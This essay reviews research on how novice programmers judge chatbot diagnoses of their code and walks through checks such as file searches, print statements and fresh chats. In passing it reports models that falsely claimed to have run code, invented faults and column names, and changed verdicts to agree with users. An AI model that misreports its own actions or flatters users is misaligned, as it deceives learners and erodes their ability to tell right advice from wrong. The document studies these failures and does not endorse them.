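Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, tested how well 32 students who had taken one introductory programming course could predict what code returns. In each of five tasks, the students first read a description of a function and predicted its output for three inputs. Then they read a Python function written by the model Code Llama and predicted its output for the same inputs. Half of the functions were faulty, and the researchers had warned the students about bugs.

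The students got all three outputs right in 59% of tasks when working from the description, but in only 32.5% when working from the code. They did significantly worse on the faulty functions. Twenty-nine of the 32 students gave, at least once, the same wrong output for the code as they had predicted from the description. They had probably worked out what the function was meant to do and assumed the code did that, though only three said so afterwards.

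Unfamiliar code could also look wrong when it was fine. One student noticed that a function called itself, which is a standard technique called recursion. Without a chatbot's prompting, the student took this for a mistake and predicted an error for every input. A chatbot that blamed the recursive call would easily have convinced this student.

A learner would probably do better on her own program, because it contains only what she has written herself, while more than half of the students met Python features they didn't know. But the result still makes it hard to assume that someone who has finished a first course can check a diagnosis just by reading.

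A learner who gets a program working with a model's help may still be unable to judge that help. In *The Widening Gap* (2024), Prather and colleagues observed 21 novice programming students using AI tools. According to Zi and colleagues' summary, 20 completed the task, but those who struggled along the way overestimated their ability. Prather and colleagues called this an "illusion of competence".

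Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, tested more directly whether knowledge helps. They gave 50 undergraduates 14 Python problems, each with a chatbot recommendation that the researchers had written in advance. Eight recommendations were correct and six were wrong, for example because of a faulty loop condition. Students could follow or ignore each one.

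Overreliance was the share of wrong recommendations a student followed, and underreliance was the share of good ones a student rejected. Appropriate reliance was the share of all 14 that the student handled correctly. These are the main correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Students' own ratings | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming literacy (before the task) | 0.370 | not significant | −0.439 |
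| Confidence in their programming, or self-efficacy (before) | 0.333 | not significant | −0.308 |
| Enjoyment of effortful thinking (before) | 0.371 | not significant | −0.312 |
| Trust in the chatbot (after the task) | −0.303 | 0.441 | not significant |
| Satisfaction with the chatbot (after) | −0.292 | 0.348 | not significant |

In the table, students who rated their programming literacy higher rejected fewer good recommendations but did not follow significantly fewer bad ones. This supports a weaker claim than Pitts and colleagues' description of literacy as protection against flawed advice. These students' better overall score may come mostly from recognising good advice. With only 50 students, a correlation weaker than about 0.28 would not have reached significance, so literacy may still offer some protection that the study was too small to detect.

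### Diagnoses that fit the symptom

A wrong diagnosis is harder to dismiss when it would explain what the learner sees. The invented second definition of `average` could explain the result of 23.33 because it could contain any code. Python gives no warning about duplicate definitions, so the lack of an error message doesn't count against the claim either. The learner can refute it only by looking at the program.

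A real conversation shows how persuasive an explanation can be when it fits the error. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) examines public logs of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. One user asked for a program to analyse a weather dataset at a web address, which the model could not open. The program it generated used guessed column names: Month, Day and Hour. When the program failed because those columns didn't exist, the model's response was to advise the user to make sure that the dataset had loaded correctly and contained them.

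The model was right that missing columns caused the error. But it had made up the column names, and the user's data was fine. Someone who followed its advice would have searched the data for a fault that was in the model's code. Another user who had the same kind of error worked out the cause alone.

In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025) recorded what happens when programmers act on plausible but wrong advice. They randomly assigned 29 volunteers to debug either with GPT-4o mini or without AI. Four people in the AI group didn't take part, leaving 10 with the model and 15 without. Participants had up to two hours to fix nine faulty programs in Eiffel, a language that lets programmers state what each part of a program must guarantee. A proof tool then checked mathematically whether each corrected program met its guarantees, so a fix that worked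 only for a few test inputs would not pass.

In several sessions, participants got stuck in what Huang and colleagues call a "hallucination loop". The model suggests a wrong fix for the bug, the programmer tries it, and the proof fails. The programmer then tries to repair the fix, and the proof fails again. This typically happened on the two hardest tasks, for which the model couldn't produce a correct fix. After several rounds, participants usually still didn't understand why the code was failing.

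In a variant of the loop, the model listed several problems with one program, some of which did not exist, and suggested several fixes. The participant tried the fixes one at a time and gave up before reaching the one that worked.

The loop is striking because participants got an unambiguous verdict after every attempt. A failed proof shows that the code is still wrong, but not that the diagnosis was wrong. The programmer may have carried out the fix incorrectly, or the program may have a second bug. A novice has even more reason to blame her own attempt.

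Overall, participants without AI solved more tasks and submitted fewer wrong solutions. But people with less than five years of programming experience did much better with the model, while more experienced programmers did somewhat better without it. On average, the less experienced group sent the model 25 prompts and used its output 10 times, compared with 4.9 prompts and 0.9 uses for the more experienced group.

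These comparisons are weak evidence. Only 10 people used AI, so Huang and colleagues avoided detailed statistical analysis, and all four people who dropped out came from the same group. Someone with four years of experience is also hardly a novice in the sense used here. The recordings are better evidence that the loop exists, but Huang and colleagues didn't count how often it occurred, and a current model would probably solve more of the nine tasks.

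### Confident wording and imagined test runs

Students know that chatbots can be wrong. In *Scaffolding Metacognition in Programming Education*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 248 students in a first-year Python course in Japan between 2023 and 2025. About 90% described themselves as beginners. In questionnaires, students complained that the course's AI assistant could "sound confident while being wrong" and that they couldn't tell whether its answers were correct. One wrote that students who ask without thinking first "might absorb wrong information without noticing". Another noticed the assistant basing its answer on an earlier, unrelated question.

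Knowing that some answers are wrong doesn't help a student identify which ones, and the tone of a reply helps little. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* that most public chatbots write confidently and eloquently by default, even when hallucinating.

Some evidence suggests that polished writing makes mistakes harder to notice. *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Kabir and colleagues examined ChatGPT's answers to questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. More than half of the answers contained errors, and participants missed the errors in nearly 40% of cases. They often preferred ChatGPT's explanations to correct human ones because of their clarity and professional tone.

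That comparison can't fully separate tone from content, because ChatGPT's answers differed from the human ones in both. A cleaner experiment would give novices the same wrong diagnosis in confident and hesitant wording and count how many accepted each version.

The correlation between trust and overreliance in Pitts and colleagues' study is also hard to interpret. They suggest a "false-confidence loop", in which each recommendation a student accepts increases their trust and makes the next one easier to accept. But they measured trust in this chatbot only after the task. Students who followed wrong advice without noticing the errors would have seen fewer mistakes, so they would have rated the chatbot as more trustworthy. The students' general trust in AI before the task didn't significantly predict overreliance, which fits this simpler explanation.

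The students had some awareness of the problem, since those who followed more bad advice also tended to rate themselves as more reliant (r = 0.355). But most of Bo and colleagues' participants never noticed that one of their chatbots was agreeing with their mistakes.

A learner may also trust a diagnosis because she thinks the chatbot has run her program. O'Brien and colleagues used language models to screen 11,429 conversations about Python, and then read 754 of them. In 450, the user asked for something that presupposed an ability the assistant didn't have. The most common was internet access, but in 84 conversations the user asked the assistant to run code or show its actual output, which it could not do.

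The model explicitly said it couldn't do something in only 35.7% of those 84 conversations. In one of the others, a user asked for the result of some code, and the model replied that it had run the code and gave a plausible output. Some users may have been testing the assistant, so a request doesn't prove they believed it could run code. The screening may also have missed some cases, so 84 is a minimum.

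If the learner believes that the chatbot ran her six lines, then "the second definition overrides the first" sounds like a report of what happened. She is sometimes right, because many chatbots can run code. A learner who doesn't know whether hers did so this time can easily trust a guess as much as a test result.

### When the chatbot repeats its claim

If the learner objects and the chatbot repeats that `average` is defined twice, she may doubt her own reading. She has been wrong about her code before, and she has only her own count of the definitions to set against the chatbot's detailed explanation. This seems likely, but it is a conjecture.

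None of the studies described here covers a novice arguing with a chatbot that kept misdiagnosing the novice's own code. Pitts and colleagues let students ask their chatbot follow-up questions but report no results from those exchanges. Huang and colleagues recorded people returning to failed fixes, but in programs the researchers had supplied. The logs that O'Brien and colleagues studied contain real arguments, but the users are anonymous, so their experience is unknown.

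*Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (Singh, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) offers a little indirect evidence. The researchers asked 97 graduate students in an online data science course to write hints for someone else's faulty code. One group worked alone, a second could look at a hint from GPT-4 at any time, and a third wrote their own hint first, then revised it after seeing GPT-4's. The researchers warned the second and third groups that GPT-4's hints could be wrong or incomplete.

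One student in the third group found a mistake and explained how to fix it, then deleted that fix after seeing GPT-4's hint. Singh and colleagues think the student may have deleted it because GPT-4 hadn't mentioned the mistake. If an omission can have that effect, a hint that explicitly contradicts the student might have a stronger one, but this is a single case.

Students in both AI groups also struggled to find mistakes that GPT-4 had missed. Most of these were difficult logical errors, which the students might well have missed anyway. But most of the students also overlooked an easy one, in which the code rounded its answer to five decimal places although the instructions said not to.

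Even a learner who doubts the chatbot may respond by asking it for more help. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) studied 252 pupils in Tokyo using a maths tutor with a cartoon fox. They told some pupils that the fox could make mistakes, and told the others only to read its messages carefully. The warned pupils asked it for more hints (1.09 per step compared with 0.75), and their error rate didn't change significantly.

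The fox never made a mistake, so the experiment can't show whether a warning helps pupils catch one. But pupils did ask for more help from a source they had just been given a reason to doubt. A learner who asks the chatbot to explain the second definition again would be doing much the same.

Some users do challenge a wrong answer. In one of the logs that O'Brien and colleagues read, a user asked for the number of parameters in a neural network. The model gave a total of 7,155,072 and a script for checking it. The user ran the script, got 6,565,536, and asked why the numbers were different, and the model replied that its calculation was wrong. Another user objected that the model had misstated the subject of a linked article in its summary. Both users had something outside the model's reply to check it against.

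### What wrong feedback does to learning

Results are mixed on whether wrong feedback hurts learning, although we would expect it to when learners can't recognise the errors. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups for twelve maths problems. One group got correct feedback from a language model, one got feedback that was wrong half the time, one got feedback that always contained an error, and one got no feedback. The learners answered the same two questions before and after each lesson.

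The group given only correct feedback and the group given only faulty feedback both improved significantly, and both learned significantly more than the group given no feedback. Learners given only faulty feedback were also more confused and spent more time on the problems than those given none. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result.

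Their extended abstract reports how accurate learners thought the feedback was, but not how many errors they noticed. Ratings fell as the share of errors rose, so learners did notice something was wrong, and those with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback as inaccurate. This was the only outcome on which prior knowledge changed the effect of the feedback.

An ordinary chatbot mixes right and wrong answers, so it is more like the tutor that was wrong half the time. The group with that tutor showed no significant improvement. This doesn't prove that mixed feedback is worse than feedback that is always wrong, but it makes the always-wrong group's good result less reassuring.

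Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues found a more moderate effect in an experiment reported in *Math Education with Large Language Models*. Learners who saw incorrect explanations from a model gained more than those who saw only the correct answer, but less than those who saw correct explanations.

Both experiments were about maths, and neither asked learners to change something that already worked. Being told about a fault that isn't there can lead a beginner to break a correct program, so these results probably understate the harm of wrong diagnoses.

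### The cost of rejecting good advice

Students can be good at rejecting wrong answers when someone asks them to judge. Deutsch and Oca showed 38 engineering students four physics solutions written by GPT-5.1, two of them wrong. The students rejected the wrong solutions 94.7% and 89.5% of the time, but they also rejected the correct ones 10.5% and 31.6% of the time. Students who used AI more often tended to judge less accurately (ρ = −0.364).

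The test had only four problems, and asking students whether the solution was correct gave them a reason to doubt it. A learner who wants her program to work may never ask that question. The students had also studied the relevant physics, whereas a novice programmer often lacks the equivalent knowledge.

The chatbot's accuracy determines how much this suspicion costs:

share of rejections that are justified = wrong answers rejected ÷ all answers rejected

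In a sample of beginners' chat logs from the course, Ma, Li and colleagues found that the assistant's replies were correct for 95.5% of requests to explain an error message and 95.3% of requests to check code. Its replies were correct for only 80% of requests to fix code, although the rounding of the published percentages suggests that this figure may be based on as few as 30 replies. A common failure was making unnecessary changes, which sometimes made correct code faulty.

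If beginners judged these replies as well as the engineering students judged physics, then out of 1,000 replies to requests to check code, they would reject 43 of the 47 wrong ones but also 201 of the 953 right ones. Only 18% of their rejections would be justified. For requests to correct code, they would reject 184 wrong replies and 168 right ones, so about 52% of their rejections would be justified. This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines two very different groups of students. It shows that when a chatbot is right about 95% of the time, even a fairly good judge can reject far more right replies than wrong ones.

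Students who ignore the chatbot can also miss real mistakes. In the hint-writing experiment, about 45% of the hints from students working alone didn't identify any of the mistakes in the code, compared with 25% for students who could consult GPT-4 and 12.5% for those who consulted it after writing their own hint. Some of the students working alone may not have tried very hard. But about 17% of the students who could consult GPT-4 seemed to disregard its hint after reading it, and missed mistakes that it had explained correctly.

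Huang and colleagues also conclude that complete novices can benefit from a model's help with simple bugs, but they consider novices the most at risk from hallucination loops. In Pitts and colleagues' study, the students who rated their programming knowledge lowest were the most likely to reject good recommendations.

This could easily happen to the learner with the `average` program. If she decides the chatbot is useless after it invents a second definition, she may also ignore its next message, even if it correctly says that `return` is inside the loop.

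## How a learner can check a diagnosis

A diagnosis is a claim about a file or about what a program does when it runs, so a learner can turn it into a prediction and test it. If the diagnosis is that `average` has two definitions, the learner can search the file for both. If it is that the loop reads only the first score, the learner can run a loop that only prints scores and check whether it prints just one number. These tests belong outside the chat because asking the chatbot whether it is sure only produces more text from the same context.

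### Why running the code is not enough

Running code is an excellent test for one kind of hallucination, the invented method or library. Suppose the chatbot tells the learner to replace her function with `scores.average()`, where `scores` is a list. Python lists have no such method, so the program stops with the message `AttributeError: 'list' object has no attribute 'average'`. Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, argues that these inventions do little harm because the programmer sees the error at once and can fix it or paste it back into the chat. Willison worries more about mistakes that produce no error message.

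To check a diagnosis, the learner needs a test that would give a different result if the diagnosis were false. An invented fault produces no error message. Her program prints 23.33 whether the cause is a second definition or a misplaced `return`, so she can't tell from that output which is the cause. Even if her program were correct and printed 80, the chatbot could still say that it fails on some other input.

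Sometimes a learner can test a diagnosis by following the chatbot's advice. Here, the chatbot told her to delete one of the two supposed definitions of `average`. If she keeps a copy of the file and deletes the only `average` function she can find, Python reports `NameError: name 'average' is not defined`. If there were a second definition, the program would still run.

### Checking the file

A search is cheaper and safer than deleting anything. She should search for `average` rather than `def average`, because a line such as `average = 5` would also give the name a new meaning. In her file the search finds two lines:

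```
1: def average(scores):
7: print(average([70, 80, 90]))
```

Line 1 defines the function and line 7 calls it, so the file contains one definition. The search can't rule out a definition in another file, because a line such as `from helpers import *` brings in names without listing them. Her program, however, imports nothing.

The search also doesn't show that Python is running the file she searched. She may have forgotten to save it, or she may be running an older copy from another folder. In a notebook, which keeps functions in memory between runs, an old definition can survive after she has deleted it from the page. She can test for all of this by adding one line at the top of the function:

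```python
def average(scores):
    print("this average is running")
```

The program now prints:

```
this average is running
23.333333333333332
```

If another definition had replaced this one, the message would be missing. She would then have reason not to dismiss the chatbot's claim yet, though the message could also be missing because Python is running a different file.

She can also ask the chatbot to quote both definitions, with line numbers, and compare the quotations with her file. The quoted text matters more than the line numbers. *Explainable Fault Localization for Programming Assignments via LLM-Guided Annotation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in preliminary tests, models often gave poor line numbers even when the numbers were printed beside each line of the student's program. Results improved when the model returned the whole program with a comment at the end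 of each suspicious line.

Newer models still get line numbers wrong. In a side test in *CTE-Bench* (2026), models received two versions of a program and had to give the number of the line that differed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the exact line for 54.8% of 49 edits and came within one line for 91.2%. DeepSeek V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5 gave the exact line only about 7% of the time. A line number that is off by one is therefore weak evidence that a diagnosis is wrong.

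If the chatbot quotes code that appears nowhere in the file, that is strong evidence against its diagnosis. It might quote line 1 twice, or quote a "corrected" version that it wrote earlier in the chat, which would fit the idea that repeated copies in the context cause some phantom duplicates. But the chatbot can also quote a line accurately, such as `for score in scores`, and still be wrong that the line is faulty.

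### Finding the real fault

The learner has now refuted the diagnosis, but her program still prints 23.33. Next she can make the program show its intermediate values. She removes the earlier message and adds a `print` inside the loop:

```python
        total = total + score
        print("score", score, "total", total)
        return total / len(scores)
```

Before running it, she should write down what she expects, which is three lines with totals of 70, 150 and 240. She gets:

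```
score 70 total 70
23.333333333333332
```

The function stopped during its first pass through the loop. A debugger, which runs a program one line at a time, would show the function exiting at `return`.

Seeing these values can help people judge code that a model has written, though the evidence is thin. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave 17 people two tasks with five AI suggestions each. Eight used an editor that displayed every intermediate value automatically, and nine had to run the code and add their own `print` lines. All six failures to judge the suggestions properly came from the second group, but the difference was not statistically significant. One participant chose a faulty suggestion partly because of a comment in the code that it resolved ties alphabetically, which it didn't. Most participants were students, but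 nearly all used Python regularly, so they were not beginners.

Intermediate values show what happened but not always why. The single line of output also fits the learner's own theory that `for score in scores` reads only the first score. To separate the two explanations, she can cut the program down, starting with the input:

| Input | Right answer | Program prints |
|---|---|---|
| `[70]` | 70 | 70.0 |
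| `[70, 80]` | 75 | 35.0 |

The function works for one score and fails for two, so two scores are enough to study the fault. Now she cuts the code down to the loop:

```python
def average(scores):
    for score in scores:
        print(score)

average([70, 80])
```

This prints 70 and then 80. The loop reads both scores, so her theory is wrong, and the cause must be in something she removed. She puts the lines back one at a time. The program still prints both scores after she restores the two `total` lines, but it prints only 70 after she restores `return` inside the loop. When she moves `return` out of the loop, it prints both again. She makes the same change in her original program, and it prints 80.0.

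This check is convincing because the learner changes one thing at a time. If a chatbot rewrites the whole function, she can't tell which change helped. If she changes only the loop to `for i in range(len(scores))`, adds `scores[i]` each time, and leaves `return` where it was, the program still prints 23.33.

When a learner cuts a program down, a careless cut can remove the fault or add a new one. She should therefore check after each cut that the remaining program still fails in the same way, which takes patience if the program is long.

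### Asking for an input that shows the fault

Suppose the learner asks about her corrected program and the chatbot says that `/` discards the decimal part of the result. She can ask for an input on which this would give a wrong answer, such as `[70, 75]`. She works out by hand that the average is 72.5, while the claimed fault would produce 72. She runs the program and gets 72.5, so the claim is false. The list `[70, 80, 90]` would not test the claim, because its average is a whole number.

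She may also find that the chatbot is partly right. For example, it may say that the function fails on an empty list, and `average([])` does stop with a `ZeroDivisionError`. That counts as a fault only if her exercise allows empty lists.

This check is less useful when the program is already failing. The chatbot could offer `[70, 80, 90]` as proof of the second definition, and the program would print a wrong answer. This would confirm that the program has a fault, which she already knew, but not that the diagnosis is right.

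Working out the answer by hand matters because models often get it wrong. In *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*, Heickal and Lan (2026) studied 6,693 submissions from 215 students in a Python course at a US university in autumn 2025. When a program failed the instructor's tests, the student got the test verdicts, sometimes with a short written hint or a test case meant to expose the fault. GPT-4o mini wrote the hints and test cases.

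Only 66% of the test cases were valid, meaning that the student's program failed them and a correct reference program passed. In 24% of cases the reference program failed too, and the remaining 10% showed no difference between the two programs. So about 27% of the test cases that seemed to expose a fault (24 of every 90) would also have rejected a correct program. All of the students' programs in this sample were faulty. When a program is correct, no valid test case exists, so any test case the chatbot supplies will either expect the wrong answer or show nothing wrong.

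Even the valid test cases were not associated with fewer later submissions. Heickal and Lan think that beginners lack the debugging skills to use a counterexample efficiently. Students who received hints had about 2.3 times the odds of eventually solving the problem as students who got no AI feedback, while the odds for students who received test cases were not significantly different. Because the system gave feedback only after a failed submission, Heickal and Lan treat these results as associations, not as proof that the hints caused the improvement.

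A learner who finds an input that fails should keep investigating. She can add `print` lines, run the program on that input, and look for the first value that differs from what she worked out by hand.

### What a linter can tell her

A linter checks code against fixed rules without running it. Many Python linters warn when a file defines the same function twice, so if the learner's linter has such a rule and reports nothing, that counts against the chatbot's claim. However, some linters warn only if the program never used the first definition before the second one replaced it. A duplicate-code detector is a poorer choice because it looks for long stretches of repeated code, so it could miss two short functions, or two functions called `average` that work differently.

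A basic linter would also miss the real fault, because putting `return` inside a loop is legal and often correct, for example when a function should stop once it finds what it is searching for. Some stricter linters do warn about a loop that can never reach its second pass, which would have led the learner to the problem. More generally, Fahad, Asif and Tawhid (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* that tools with predefined rules often miss problems that depend on what the code means.

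GitHub's guide to reviewing AI-generated code recommends running tests and tools like these before looking for invented functions or faulty logic. That order suits professional developers, who usually have tests already. A beginner with a short file can search it faster than she can install a linter, though many editors come with one.

### Going back to the chatbot

If the learner continues the conversation, she should report what she found, since specific corrections work better than just repeating that the chatbot is wrong. She could write that a search finds one definition, that a `print` inside the loop runs once with a total of 70, and that she expected three passes and a result of 80. This message gives the symptom and the evidence without suggesting a cause.

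Leaving the suspected cause out of the prompt seems to help. In recordings of programmers working on faulty Eiffel programs, Huang and colleagues saw some participants base their questions on their own theories, such as that the fault must be in the specification. This misdirected the model, and those participants almost never got a direct solution from it. The most successful participants gave the model their code or the proof tool's output, judged its suggestions and changed only what they thought needed changing. Too few participants used AI to measure the effect, and the better programmers may simply have asked better questions.

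A learner who doesn't know whether her program has a fault should ask the chatbot whether there is one. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) compared replies to 40 yes-or-no questions with replies to matching statements, such as "Al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no sycophancy in reply to the questions and much more in reply to the statements, especially when the user sounded certain. Having the model turn a statement into a question before answering led to less sycophancy than telling it not to be sycophantic. The topics were matters of opinion and everyday advice, not code, and other models graded the replies.

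The question "What is wrong with my code?" assumes a fault, and an assumption in a question can affect the answer. *FramingQA* (2026) tests factual questions that name either the right answer or a wrong one, and finds that models answer inconsistently about the same fact when the wording changes. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to its coding tool Claude Code, warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. A better question is "Does this function return the average of any non-empty list of numbers?", because it states the requirement and allows the answer yes. The learner can ask for a fix later, because Jin and Chen found that asking for an explanation and a fix together with the verdict led to more false alarms.

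She could also ask the chatbot to list every function definition in the file before it gives a verdict. Fahad and colleagues tried a similar method on "code smells", which are signs of poor design. They told two open models that some code was clean, which was false in many cases, and the models changed up to 72% of their verdicts. When the prompt labelled the user's comment as unverified and made the models collect evidence from the code first, the rate fell to as little as 12%. Both figures are the extremes of the results. The misleading comments all said that the code was fine, and nobody seems to have tested the method on a user who wrongly believes there is a fault.

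### When to start again

Starting a new chat removes the wrong diagnosis from the context. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, a judging model found that GPT-5.2 had wrongly carried something over from its own earlier answers, such as an invented fact or faulty code, in 104 of 729 replies. When the researchers replaced the earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length and generated the replies again, all 96 errors of the three most common types disappeared.

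That result is less decisive than it looks. The researchers retried only the replies that had already gone wrong, and some would probably have come out better on a second try anyway. Also, with the earlier claim gone, the model couldn't carry it over, but it might still make the same mistake afresh, as Tran's trivia model did when asked the same questions in new chats.

Restarting has also helped models that write code. In *The Debugging Decay Index*, Adnan and Kuhn (2025) gave models six attempts at each HumanEval problem and showed them the error messages from failed attempts. Most models lost 60% to 80% of their debugging effectiveness within two or three attempts. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because models solve the easy problems first, leaving the hard ones.

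The comparison with restarts is more useful because the number of attempts stayed the same. Clearing the conversation partway through raised Llama 3.1 8B's final score from 72.6% to 82.3%. All nine models tested did better with at least one of two restart times, though Devstral solved only one more problem out of 164. These were fairly small models from 2025 or earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not part of the restart test, solved every problem within about two attempts.

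The first message in the new chat needs to include one copy of the current code, what the program should do, and what it does instead. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* found that replies got much worse when the model saw only the latest message. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that 15 models performed 39% worse on average when instructions arrived over several messages than when they arrived together, and that models that made a mistake early on tended not to recover. The learner should leave out the old diagnosis, and she may need to turn off any feature that carries notes from one chat to the next.

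She should decide in advance when to stop. Anthropic's guide advises starting a new chat with a better first message after two failed corrections. The guide gives no data for this advice, but it is consistent with Adnan and Kuhn's results and with the finding that most of the benefit of feedback comes in the first few rounds. If the new chat also fails, a third chat is unlikely to help much, and she would do better to go back to the `print` lines or ask a person.

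### Why a second chatbot's agreement proves little

A learner might paste her code into a second chatbot to see whether it reports the same fault. If the two models made their mistakes independently, agreement would be strong evidence, but they often make the same ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the relationship exactly. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

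chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two chatbots each raise a false alarm on 20% of correct programs. If their errors were independent, both would raise one on 4% of correct programs. If their errors had a correlation of 0.25, which Gorbett and colleagues found for the models' answers, both would do so on 8%, so the second chatbot would agree with 40% of the first one's false alarms.

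Across 15 open models, up to 37% of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false. Choosing the second model from a different family hardly helped. In one comparison, based on the models' internal states, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. In another, the rate was slightly higher for pairs from different families. The claims were short factual statements, so the figures for code may be quite different.

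*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer, and that this was more common among accurate models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some confident errors on hard science questions, but in a sample of only 46.

A second chatbot's diagnosis can still be useful if the learner treats it as a list of places to look. Liu and colleagues combined the suggestions of several models to rank the lines of a student's program by how likely they were to contain the fault. If one chatbot attributes the fault to a second definition and the other to `return`, at least one of them is probably wrong about the program. The comparison is more useful if she gives the second chatbot only the code and the symptom, because asking it to confirm the first diagnosis makes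 it more likely to agree.

### Which checks have evidence from novices

| Check | Closest test | Who or what it tested |
|---|---|---|
| Search the file, confirm which file runs | None | Rests on how Python works |
| Compare quotations with the file | Liu and colleagues | Models, on students' programs |
| Watch intermediate values | Ferdowsi and colleagues | 17 people, mostly students with Python experience |
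| Cut the program down | None | Rests on reasoning |
| Try an input supplied by the model | Heickal and Lan | 215 students in a first course |
| Use a linter | None | Rests on the tools' rules |
| Ask a neutral question | Dubois and colleagues | Models, on topics other than code |
| Start a fresh chat | Adnan and Kuhn | Models writing code |

Only the study of hints and test cases involved novices, and its students already knew their programs were failing. The lack of evidence matters because several of these checks require the skills beginners find hardest. *Designing for Novice Debuggers* (2025) cites research showing that most students have more trouble understanding the program, testing it and locating the error than repairing it. A beginner can probably manage the file search and the one-line message inside the function without much help. Predicting three totals and noticing that only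 one appears takes more understanding, and many beginners will need someone to show them how.

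## What teachers and tool makers can do

Introductory courses rarely teach students how to test a diagnosis. Teachers can have students practice this, and tool makers can automate some of the checks so that they run before a learner sees the chatbot's answer.

### Practising on other people's bugs

In *HypoCompass*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2023) describe a practice system in which the student plays a teaching assistant and a language model plays classmates who have written faulty programs.

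In one exercise, a function should return the first number in a list that is greater than a given key, or `None` if there isn't one. The student first writes tests and sorts them by what might go wrong, such as no number being large enough. Then a simulated classmate, Bob, shows a program that returns `None` for the list `[1, 2, 3]` and the key 2 when it should return 3. Bob's function stops after checking the first number, and the student picks this explanation from several candidates. Bob then moves `return None` out of the loop. His mistake is almost the same as the one in the `average` program.

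If the student picks a wrong explanation, Bob says he is confused and points out how it conflicts with what his program does. The wrong explanations are plausible because the software takes them from other faulty programs that behave much like Bob's. The student therefore practises rejecting wrong explanations that fit many of the symptoms.

In *How to Teach Programming in the AI Era?*, the same team (Ma, Shen and colleagues) tested the system on 19 novices from four US institutions. After practice, students' scores on a debugging test rose by 11.7% and the time they needed fell by 13.6%. They improved most at explaining the bug behind a failed test, with scores up 15.8%. Their scores for writing a thorough set of tests rose by only 6.1%, but they worked 23.6% faster. The students practised on bugs written by a model, while people wrote the bugs in the debugging test, so the skill seems to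 carry over. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may come from taking a similar test twice.

The study measured how well students debugged but didn't test whether they could reject wrong advice. Students knew that Bob's program was faulty, and a person had checked the explanations beforehand. The software also discards any correct programs it generates, so students never start with one. A teacher could include a correct program, attach a confident report of a fault that isn't there, and ask students for a test that would disprove the report. This would take little time to try, since an instructor with the model's help needed about 15 minutes to check and edit a set of exercises, while an experienced teaching assistant took about an hour to write one.

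### Thinking before seeing an answer

Other tools withhold or delay the answer so that learners have to think for themselves. In *How Does LLM-powered Coding Assistance Shape Incidental Learning?*, Tran-Le, Thomas and colleagues tested LeetCoach, an assistant instructed to ask guiding questions and never give a full solution. Nineteen students, nine of them novices, solved one programming problem alone, one with LeetCoach and then another alone. The novices did better on the last problem than on the first, but the gains were not statistically significant and the study had no control group. The study measured how well students solved the problems and what they thought of LeetCoach, but not whether they could reject wrong advice.

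A model that guides students with questions can still report a fault that isn't in the code. For example, it might ask "What happens when Python reaches your second definition of `average`?" when the program defines `average` only once. LeetCoach's instructions also tell the model to resist pressure from students who demand code. That rule is reasonable, but a model that also applied it to factual corrections would be more likely to persist in a wrong diagnosis.

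Delaying the chatbot's answer has better support. In the hint-writing experiment by Singh and colleagues, students who wrote their own hint before seeing GPT-4's were significantly better at identifying mistakes than those who worked alone, while those who could consult GPT-4 at any time were not. The students who wrote first took a median of 28 minutes on the first assignment, compared with 11 or 12 for the other groups, but the difference was small by the second assignment. Scores on a later test of data manipulation and debugging did not differ significantly.

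This study comes closer to measuring how students handle wrong advice, because the researchers deliberately let the quality of GPT-4's hints vary. Thinking first gave only partial protection. After seeing GPT-4's hint, about 52% of the students improved their own, but about 39% made a change for the worse, such as adding irrelevant information or giving away the solution. (Some did both.)

The largest and newest experiment was about maths. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, taught 400 adults to write equations for problems about fences. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation, a second also saw a general explanation, and a third also saw an explanation of their own error. A fourth group talked with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which asked each person questions until they corrected the error themselves or ran out of turns.

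The conversations led to a correct answer after 131 of 206 errors (64%). On questions like the ones they had practised, the group that had conversations scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the two groups that read explanations, a difference that only just reached significance (p = .048). It had no advantage on the other questions. The conversations took nearly twice as long, but people found them less frustrating. Both results contradicted the predictions of Asher and colleagues, who had expected the conversations to bring no learning benefit and to feel more burdensome.

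Explaining a person's own error had no detectable benefit over the general explanation. If this also holds for programming, diagnosing a beginner's specific error may help less than it seems. But everyone in this comparison also saw the correct answer, which a learner with a broken program doesn't have.

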